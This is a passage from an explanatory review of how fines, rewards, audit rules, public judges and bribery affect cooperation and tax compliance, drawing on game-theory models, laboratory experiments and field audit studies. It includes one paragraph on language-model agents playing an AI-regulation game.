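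The 2025 paper extends the method to games in which the defector's advantage depends on the number of cooperators. When selection is strong, the cost in the prisoner's dilemma rises, falls and rises again. In the stag hunt it peaks and then drops sharply, because a cooperative majority sustains itself. In the snowdrift game, the cost of rewards only rises. The 2023 paper shows that an authority can save money by rewarding cooperators when cooperators are rare and fining defectors when defectors are rare, much like the switching policy of Chen and colleagues.

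These sums leave out two costs. They include no spending while everyone behaves alike, which is accurate for fines in an honest population but omits the cost of rewarding a whole population of cooperators. The sums also leave out the cost of inspection, because the authority is assumed to know who defects. If it had to inspect people at a cost k each, it would keep paying when everyone cooperates, which is most of the time if the fine is large enough.

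### The cheapest policy and the best one

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, found that the cheapest policy is often not the best for the population. They measured welfare as everyone's payoffs minus the authority's spending. If a unit spent on rewards adds more than one unit to a cooperator's payoff, the reward that maximises welfare is larger than the smallest one that meets the cooperation target. When rewards are inefficient, the same policy can both minimise cost and maximise welfare.

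The fine that maximises welfare is often zero. Nguyen and colleagues found a positive optimal fine in an example where the benefit of cooperation was 25 times its cost. If fines and rewards are equally efficient, rewards do better in a population of 100 as long as each unit of spending changes a payoff by at least 0.087.

Two assumptions weaken the case against fines. The first is that fines are a pure loss, whereas real fines go to the treasury and so are mostly transfers, as in the tax game. The second is that welfare is summed only over the periods when the population is mixed, which favors policies that keep it mixed for longer. This helps explain why the best positive incentive is close to the one that exactly cancels the defector's advantage, at which the population drifts longest.

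Among the ten farmers, a fine of 1.5 keeps everyone cooperating almost all the time. Each farmer then earns 1 more per round than if all defected, and the authority spends almost nothing. With no fine, nearly all rounds end in mutual defection. Over the whole history the fine is clearly better, even though the benefit of cooperation is only twice its cost.

### When fines only slow the decline

Weak punishment can also merely delay defection. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each interacting with four neighbours. Some cooperators also paid to punish defectors or reward cooperators, and an outside authority could punish any type of player.

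Fining defectors was the only institutional punishment that raised cooperation, but cooperation still declined. When peer punishments and rewards were small, it fell to zero whatever the authority did. When peer punishments and rewards were five times as large as their cost, fining defectors preserved some cooperation, but less than a third of the starting level.

This follows from the payoffs, which were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and the institutional fine of 1 per encounter. The fine lowers T − R from 2 to 1 and P − S from 1 to 0, so when an authority acts alone, a player still gains by defecting against a cooperator. A fine above 2 would make both differences negative. The simulations therefore show what happens below the deterrence threshold but provide little evidence about larger fines.

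The authority did the most harm when it punished peer punishers, for example because it regarded them as vigilantes, and cooperation almost disappeared. When it paid rewards instead, cooperation was highest if it rewarded players who punished or rewarded others. Rewarding plain cooperators worked no better than doing nothing, because the money also went to second-order free-riders.

### Taxpayers, judges and bribes

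A tax can solve the funding problem if people who evade it lose something they value. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024), they lose their reputation. Players in this model look at a person's standing to decide whether to pay c to give that person b. A person is in good standing after helping someone good or refusing to help someone bad. When everyone judges privately, opinions diverge until half the population regards any given person as bad, whatever that person does. Defectors then do better than cooperators, and cooperation collapses.

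A public judge who announces one verdict for everyone prevents this. If the judge errs with probability u, cooperators are in good standing 1 − u of the time and earn (b − c)(1 − u) on average. Without a judge they earn nothing, so they would accept a tax of up to this amount. Let t be the tax as a share of this maximum.

The judge audits each taxpayer with probability a per round and gives evaders a bad reputation. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that cooperators who evade the tax cannot spread if

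a > t

An evader saves a share t of the net gain from cooperation and risks losing at least all of it for a round, so this is a version of the threshold g/F. People who evade the tax and also refuse to help anyone cannot spread if b/c exceeds

1 + 2u(1 − a) / [1 − t − 2u(1 − a)]

This formula holds only if 1 − t is larger than 2u(1 − a). If the tax is too high or audits are too rare, such defectors spread no matter how valuable cooperation is.

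The judge may also take bribes. Suppose somebody audits the judge with probability q per round, and a judge caught taking a bribe loses the job and the salary. The salary is the tax from all N people, Nt(b − c)(1 − u). A judge will accept any bribe larger than q times this sum. A defector who pays the bribe every round always has a good reputation and earns b minus the bribe, while an honest taxpayer earns (1 − t)(b − c)(1 − u). Rearranging the condition of Kessinger and Plotkin, bribery does not spread if

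q > (1/N) × [1 + (b/[(b − c)(1 − u)] − 1) / t]

With 1,000 people, b = 3, c = 1 and a judge who errs 5% of the time, the required audit rates are:

| Tax, as a share of the gain from cooperation | Judge's salary | Audits of taxpayers, more than | Audits of the judge, more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 10% | 0.68% |
| 25% | 475 | 25% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 950 | 50% | 0.22% |

The judge needs to be audited far less often than the taxpayers because a single briber has to compensate the judge for risking a salary that 1,000 people pay. A higher tax makes the judge harder to bribe but gives everyone else more reason to evade. The audit rates in the last column also deter defectors who would bribe the judge only after an audit catches them. Such a defector earns 0.285 on average in a round without an audit and b minus the bribe in a round with one, and in this example both are less than an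 honest taxpayer earns.

Kessinger and Plotkin assume that whoever audits the judge is honest and works for free. Sigmund and colleagues likewise leave open "who guards the guardians". The low audit rates in the last column reduce the problem, since a society can check one judge carefully, but a corrupt auditor would undo the result.

### Regulators who may not bother

A regulator who takes no bribes can still fail by not inspecting. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) takes its payoffs from an earlier evolutionary model of AI regulation. Users choose whether to trust AI systems, developers choose whether to follow safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. Following the rules costs a developer 0.5 and the fine for breaking them is 1.5, so developers comply if the chance of enforcement is above one in three. Enforcement costs a regulator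 0.5, punishing a developer costs another 0.5, and the government pays a bonus for each unsafe developer caught. If users trust AI whatever regulators do, this is the inspection game. Regulators gain from enforcing only when the share of unsafe developers exceeds 0.5/(bonus − 0.5), which is 20% for a bonus of 3. A larger bonus lowers that share but cannot bring it to zero. In the evolutionary model, the usual outcome was that users trusted AI, developers broke the rules and regulators did nothing.

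Regulators have a stronger reason to enforce if users trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. In the model, a regulator gains 4 when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales. A strict regulator then earns 3.5 even if every developer complies, and a lenient one earns nothing. But if enforcement costs 5, the strict regulator loses 1 when everyone complies, and the bonus for catching violators cannot help because there are none. Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the users, regulators and developers. With conditional trust, agents running on GPT-4o moved towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, while agents running on Mistral Large showed little trust. Because the results differed under the same payoffs, these simulations are weak evidence about how real users and regulators would behave.

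## What experiments and tax records show

Experiments test the models more directly than tax records do. In most of them, students receive an income and choose how much to declare, and a computer audits some reports and collects fines. The experimenter sets the audit probability and the fine, so the deterrence threshold g/F is known. Tax records cover real taxpayers and larger sums, but researchers rarely know a taxpayer's true income or beliefs about audits.

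### Constant audits below the threshold

When the audit probability is constant and below g/F, the simplest model predicts that everyone defects. *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* (Tan and Yim, 2010) tested this case with 64 students at Tilburg University. In each of 30 rounds, a student had an income of €25 or €10, with equal probability. A student with €25 could save €10 in tax by reporting only €10, but a student caught cheating paid the €10 plus a €10 fine. So g is 10, F is 20 and the threshold g/F is 50%. The computer audited each low report with a probability of 40%.

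In *Who is audited?*, Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2017) put students in Japan into groups of four and gave each an income of up to 1,000 yen. The students paid 20% tax on what they declared, and an audit cost them 60% of what they had hidden, so they gained on average from hiding income only if the chance of an audit was below one in three. In one version, with 24 students, the computer audited one member of each group at random.

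Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2025), in *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, ran a similar game in Brno, Czech Republic, with a 60% tax. Audited participants lost all the income they had hidden, so the threshold audit probability, above which reporting income pays more on average than hiding it, was 60%. In the version with a constant audit probability, each of the 45 participants faced a 40% chance of an audit.

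| Experiment | Audit probability | Threshold | Predicted honesty | Observed honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Yim | 40% | 50% | 0% | 39% of high-income reports |
| Kamijo and colleagues | 25% | 33% | 0% | 51% of income declared |
| Fišar and colleagues | 40% | 60% | 0% | 53% of income declared |

Risk aversion can explain much of this honesty. In the Tilburg game, a student with a high income could report honestly and receive €12.50, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of €22.50 and a 40% chance of €2.50. The gamble pays €14.50 on average, but someone whose utility is the square root of income values it the same as a certain €12.10, and so reports honestly.

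About 60% of the students switched between honesty and cheating, while 29% cheated whenever they could and 12.5% never did. Caution cannot explain the switching. Tan and Yim got the best fit from a model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and also make random errors. Compliance therefore changes gradually around the threshold instead of jumping from none to full.

Blackwell's (2007) meta-analysis of twenty laboratory studies, cited by Tan and Yim, found that compliance rose with the audit probability and with the fine, while the tax rate made no significant difference. It is less clear whether audits or fines work better. Kamijo and colleagues contrast the early experiment with 15 students, which slightly favoured heavy fines, with a Swiss study from 1989 that found no significant effect of punishment.

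### Punishment that may not happen

Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, varied the probability of punishment on both sides of a threshold. At the University of Nottingham, 96 students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 units per round and could put any of them into a common pool, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another player, up to ten times per target. A draw from a bingo cage determined whether the group's punishments took effect that round, with a probability of 100%, 80% or 20% depending on the session.

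The payoffs show why 20% might be too low. If the other three contribute everything, a free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, compared with 32 for contributing, so the gain is 12. Punishment could not reduce income below zero, so the free-rider could lose at most 44. The probability therefore had to be at least 12/44, or 27%, to deter this player. Even the harshest punishment was too weak at 20%, while a total of six deduction points from the group was enough at 80%.

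Contributions rose over the ten rounds when punishment was certain or 80% likely, and after the first round they did not differ significantly between these two conditions. When punishment was 20% likely, contributions fell from the second round onwards. Players did not punish less when their decisions would rarely take effect, and in the middle rounds they assigned more points to low contributors at 20% than at the higher probabilities. This may be partly because punishers paid nothing for points that did not take effect, whereas real enforcers often spend time and money on cases that fail.

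An earlier experiment by Walker and Halloran (2004), in which people played only once, found no significant effect of uncertain punishment. Repetition may explain the difference. In the first round of Sousa's experiment, contributions were still higher at 20% than at 80%, so players apparently had to see free-riders escape punishment before they changed their behaviour.

### Rules that depend on a person's own record

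An authority can also inspect people more often after catching them. Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988. In the irrigation example, the gain is again 1 and the fine 5, so the threshold is 20%. Suppose the district inspects farmers on its ordinary list 10% of the time and farmers on a watch list 15% of the time. It moves a farmer to the watch list after finding weeds, and back after an inspection that finds none.

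In any single round, the expected gain from cheating is 0.5 on the ordinary list and 0.25 on the watch list. But a farmer who always cheats ends up on the watch list for good and gains 0.25 on average. A farmer who cheats on the ordinary list and obeys on the watch list spends 60% of the time on the ordinary list and gains 0.3 on average. A patient farmer therefore obeys 40% of the time, although the district never inspects anyone often enough to deter cheating in a single round.

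This requires farmers to plan ahead. People who copy whoever did better in the last round would cheat on both lists. *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared random audits with two schemes based on past behaviour in a laboratory experiment. The two schemes needed fewer inspections, but random audits produced higher compliance.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) also tested Harrington's model in the laboratory. In all of these schemes, a person's audit probability depends on that person's own record and does not change when others cheat. Experiments with these schemes therefore cannot test the tipping points and mixtures of cooperators and defectors that result when enforcement varies with the share of defectors.

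### A capped number of audits

Tan and Yim did test such a rule. In another version of their experiment, again with 64 students, the computer could audit at most two members of each group of eight. If two or fewer reported a low income, it audited all of them. If more did, it chose two at random. The audit probability for each low report therefore fell from 100% with two reports to 25% with eight, a form of decreasing enforcement.

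Whether the rule creates a tipping point depends on how many people have low incomes, because their honest reports use up audits too. A lone cheat could go unnoticed when half the students had low incomes, but stood out in a further version where 90% had high incomes. The table gives the probabilities implied by the rule and the results. The threshold is 50% in both cases.

| Chance of a high income | Audit probability, lone cheat | Audit probability, all cheat | Prediction | High-income students who cheated | Last ten rounds |
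|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 25% | Defection takes over | 57% | 53% |
| 90% | 95% | 25% | Bistable, tipping point at 57% honest | 34% | 26% |

In the first row, cheating was about as common as under constant audits of 40%, where the figures were 61% and 58%. The capped rule used an average of 2 audits per group and round, compared with 2.56 under the constant rule. Tan and Yim conclude that the capped rule is more cost-effective, but the comparison favours it because the computer audited only 32% of low reports under the cap and 40% under the constant rule. A constant probability of 32% might have deterred almost as many people with just as few audits. The cap's advantage in planning is clearer, because an authority that audits each report independently must be ready to audit all eight.

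The second row is consistent with the bistable prediction. Cheating was already rarer in the first round than under the other rules, and it declined further, as the model predicts for a population that starts on the honest side of the tipping point. No group started on the other side, so the experiment does not show whether widespread cheating would have persisted. Cheating did not disappear, which again suggests that people make errors or differ in their preferences.

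Honesty's success is a little surprising, because for players who care only about average earnings, the tipping point of 57% gives cheating the larger basin of attraction. Tan and Yim found that about 15% of participants in the other versions were always honest, which would make the two basins almost equal. Loss aversion makes the honest outcome much easier to reach, because at the level Tan and Yim estimated, players would cheat only if they expected more than 77% of the other high-income players to cheat.

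### Auditing the lowest report

An authority that can audit only one person in a group could audit whoever reports the least. Each person's audit probability then falls when others report less, so enforcement is again decreasing. But the bad outcome of the capped rule is no longer stable, because people can choose how much to declare. If all four members of a group in the Japanese experiment declare nothing, each has a 25% chance of an audit. A member who declares 10 yen pays 2 yen in tax and is certain to avoid the audit. The others then have a reason to declare slightly more than 10 yen, and reports rise.

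Kamijo and colleagues worked out the equilibrium of this competition when nobody knows the others' incomes. People with incomes below about 306 yen should declare everything, because they are likely to be the lowest. People with higher incomes should hide some of their income, and hide more as it rises. The researchers therefore predict a stable mixture of honest and partly dishonest reports.

The experiment compared this rule with random audits and with two cut-off rules, under which the computer never audits a report above a certain amount. In each session, students played 20 rounds with changing partners, and 140 students took part in total. The predictions in the table are shares of all income, while the observed figures average the share that students declared in each report.

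| Audit rule | Predicted share declared | Observed share declared |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four at random | 0% | 51% |
| Reports below 750 yen, chance 1/3 | 94% | 59% |
| Reports below 500 yen, chance 1/2 | 75% | 64% |
| The lowest report | 68% | 66% |

Auditing the lowest report came closest to its predicted result, and honesty fell as income rose, as expected. The 750-yen cut-off, the best rule in theory, did far worse than predicted. Its audit probability of one third is exactly the threshold, so students with incomes below the cut-off had nothing to gain or lose on average by cheating, and only 37% of them reported truthfully. An authority that sets its audit probability exactly at the threshold has no margin if people are careless or mistaken.

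The ranking among the three better rules is less certain. All three clearly outperformed random audits, but simple tests found no significant differences between them. After accounting for income, attitudes and other characteristics, Kamijo and colleagues found that auditing the lowest report did better than the 750-yen cut-off (p = 0.012). Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2019), also in *Who is audited?*, later reanalysed the same experiment with a few more participants left out and found weaker evidence for this difference (p = 0.095).

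More honesty also doesn't always bring in more revenue. In theory, everyone declares nothing under random audits, which collect 75 yen per person, all of it in penalties. Auditing the lowest report collects 71 yen per person, almost all of it in tax.

### Competition when incomes differ

The lowest report in a group may come from someone who is poor. Fišar and colleagues studied this problem with 200 participants, using two competitive rules alongside constant audits. Participants in the competitive versions stayed in the same group of five for 30 rounds, and their incomes varied from 0 to 200 Czech crowns. In one version, the audit probability depended on declared income:

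audit probability = 0.4 − 0.004 × (own declaration − average declaration of the others)

Declaring 25 crowns less than the others raised a person's audit probability by 10 percentage points. In the other version, the formula used hidden income, as if the authority had a rough but unbiased estimate of what each person really earned. The expected number of audits was the same as with constant audits.

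Both rules are forms of decreasing enforcement, because a person who evades is safer when the others evade too. The payoffs show why there should still be only one stable outcome. Let I be a person's income and m the average that the others declare. Under the rule based on declarations, the declaration that maximises average earnings is

(I + m − 50) / 2

wherever this lies between zero and I. If the others each declare 10 crowns less, the best response is to declare 5 less. Since each response is only half as large as the change that caused it, the declarations converge. At the equilibrium everyone declares half of their income, and the average declaration is 50. Even if the others declared nothing, people with incomes above 50 would still declare something, so full evasion cannot last.

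The results for the last 15 rounds are in the next table. Revenue is the expected amount per person, including fines, and the Gini coefficient measures the inequality of incomes after tax and fines.

| Audits based on | Predicted declaration | Observed declaration | Revenue | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 0.363 |
| Declared income | 50 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 0.347 |
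| Estimated hidden income | 60.1 | 70.9 | 55.4 | 0.293 |

Under competition, people declared significantly more than under constant audits, even when the authority knew nothing about individual incomes. The increase was about a fifth of what the theory predicted, and revenue and inequality did not improve significantly. The rule based on declarations led to more audits of poorer participants and fewer of richer ones, who had more income to hide. When the authority had an estimate of each person's income, it audited richer participants more often, collected more revenue and reduced inequality.

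Fišar and colleagues point out that real tax authorities can first use reports from employers and banks to sort taxpayers into similar groups. Their experiment left this step out, so it probably overstates how often a real authority would audit poorer people by mistake. Such mistakes are likely to be most common for self-employment and rental income, where the authority has few other reports.

### After an audit

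The models assume that an audit affects behavior through payoffs, but it may also change a person's beliefs about the next audit. In many experiments, people declare less income right after an audit. Psychologists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the mistaken idea that a second bomb will not land in the same crater.

In *Tax compliance after an audit*, Kasper and Rablen (2023) studied how audits affected later declarations by 273 participants in Vienna. Everyone in a session had the same income in a given round and paid 25% tax on what they declared. Audited evaders paid twice the tax they had evaded. The versions of the experiment differed in how the computer chose whom to audit. The table gives the average change in the share of income people declared in the round after an audit, compared with their usual change from round to round.

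| How the computer chose audits | Change after an audit | Change after correction for limits |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with a known chance of 10% | −13.2 points | +7.3 points |
| At random, with an unknown chance between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points | +13.8 points |
| The 10% who declared least | +19.2 points | almost the same |

When participants knew the audit probability, an audit gave them no new information about it. They still lowered their estimate of it by an average of 4.3 percentage points after an audit, even though they were reminded of the true figure in every round and paid for accurate answers. When they did not know the probability, an audit was some evidence that it was high, and their estimates fell by only 2.2 points. Compliance fell by 2.8 points, but this was not statistically significant.

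When audits targeted the lowest reports, people who were audited learned that they had declared less than most others. They raised their estimate of what others declared by 4.8 points and declared more themselves. They also expected fewer audits afterwards, which was reasonable because their higher declarations made an audit less likely.

A person who already declares everything cannot declare more after an audit, and one who declares nothing cannot declare less when there is no audit. About 65% of reports in such experiments are at one of these extremes, so Kasper and Rablen repeated the analysis without the rounds in which these limits applied. The last column shows the results.

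The correction may overshoot. It leaves out people who declared everything before an audit, who could only have declared less afterwards, and people who declared nothing in a round without an audit, who could only have declared more. Both omissions raise the measured effect of an audit, even if audits do nothing. The true effect of a random audit with a known probability could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

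Other experiments fit the learning explanation. Fišar and colleagues found that participants declared 4.6 crowns less after an audit, and Kamijo and colleagues found lower compliance after a fine. Tan and Yim found no significant change under constant audits, but under the cap with half the students on high incomes, students whom the computer had caught cheating were less likely to cheat in the next round. Being caught under the cap suggests that fewer people than expected had reported low incomes.

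For the evolutionary models, the bomb-crater effect works against enforcement. A fine makes defection less attractive to copy, but an audit that makes the audited person feel safe encourages more defection. With a known 10% audit rate, the uncorrected fall of 13.2 points among audited people lowers average compliance by about 1.3 points in the next round.

### Evidence from real taxpayers

Field studies usually find that people report more tax after an audit. Kasper and Rablen list studies from several countries with this result, including an experiment on about 40,000 Danish taxpayers by Kleven and colleagues (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random sample of them and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Audited people reported more of the latter the following year.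 These results support the view that a high chance of detection, and not just honesty, keeps most wage earners compliant.

Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, studied how long the effect of an audit can last, using data on about 310,000 Norwegian taxpayers who had claimed relatively large deductions in 2013. The tax authority chose 15,000 of them at random for an audit by correspondence. About a fifth of the audited wage earners had claimed deductions they were not entitled to.

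In each of the two years after the audits, the audited group claimed over 2,000 kroner less per person in self-reported deductions than the unaudited group. In each of the following two years, it claimed just over 1,000 kroner less. Most people whose claims the authority accepted never knew about the audit. If the whole effect came from the fifth whose returns the authority corrected, they claimed about 10,000 kroner less per person in each of the first two years. Over four years, better reporting brought in more extra tax than the audits recovered immediately.

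Choosing whom to audit at random was essential because deductions also fell among people without a random audit. Their average self-reported deductions went from about 49,000 kroner to 36,000 and then 30,000 over the same two years, because many had claimed unusually large deductions only once. Without this comparison group, the fall would have looked like an effect of the audits. The data don't show whether audited taxpayers claimed less because they feared another audit or because they knew the rules better. Some had probably made honest mistakes and would have claimed less once they understood the law.

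In the United States, the effect of an audit on tax compliance depends on the type of audit. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers, of whom over 3,000 had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return and almost 14,000 had a mail audit. The study separated audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return from those that began afterwards.

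| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax up 42% | Reported tax up 21% |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year, 6% in the second | Up 26% |

The IRS did not choose the audited taxpayers at random, so Beer and colleagues weighted the unaudited ones to resemble them on more than 200 characteristics, including the agency's risk scores. This makes the comparison more credible, but the two groups could still differ in ways the records do not show. Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results.

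An audit by mail may teach people that the authority checks only superficially. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people audited by mail said they had not been audited. But this does not explain why only the early mail audits reduced compliance, and the researchers leave the question open. About 85% of US audits of individuals were by mail in 2023. They cost about $564 each, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. An overall audit rate therefore combines checks that may have opposite effects on later behaviour.

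### Why tipping points remain largely untested

All the laboratory rules above that link one person's audit probability to what others do are forms of decreasing enforcement. In the laboratory, increasing enforcement appears mainly in inspection games. Unlike the earlier calculations, none of the experiments in this section compares decreasing and increasing enforcement with the same average amount of auditing.

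A proper test of bistability would apply the same audit rule to groups that start with different levels of cheating. For example, groups could play without audits until cheating became common, and then play under the cap of two audits, with 90% of players having high incomes. The simple model predicts that if more than 43% of the high-income players were cheating when the audits began, the rest would join them. People may also reach widespread cheating deliberately. Tan and Yim cite an experiment by Alm and McKee (2004) in which allowing taxpayers to talk could help them coordinate on reporting nothing.

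Participants in the experiments also had little opportunity to imitate each other. Students in Tilburg saw only their own results, and those in Japan saw only their own history, so they could learn from experience but not copy a more successful player. Sousa's participants saw what others in their group contributed, but only for ten rounds and in groups of four. Learning from one's own results can push behaviour in the same direction as imitation, but each person has to discover separately that cheating earns more.

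Field studies observe real populations but rarely change the rule that everyone faces. The random audits in Norway reached about 5% of the taxpayers in the study. Comparing audited people with others under the same system cannot show whether a higher national audit rate would move the country to a different stable outcome. Effects on people who only hear about an audit are closer to what the models describe. Kasper and Rablen cite three studies in which unaudited taxpayers complied more after learning of someone else's audit. An audit can therefore reduce defection among people it does not target, and comparisons between audited and unaudited taxpayers will understate its effect when the news reaches both groups.
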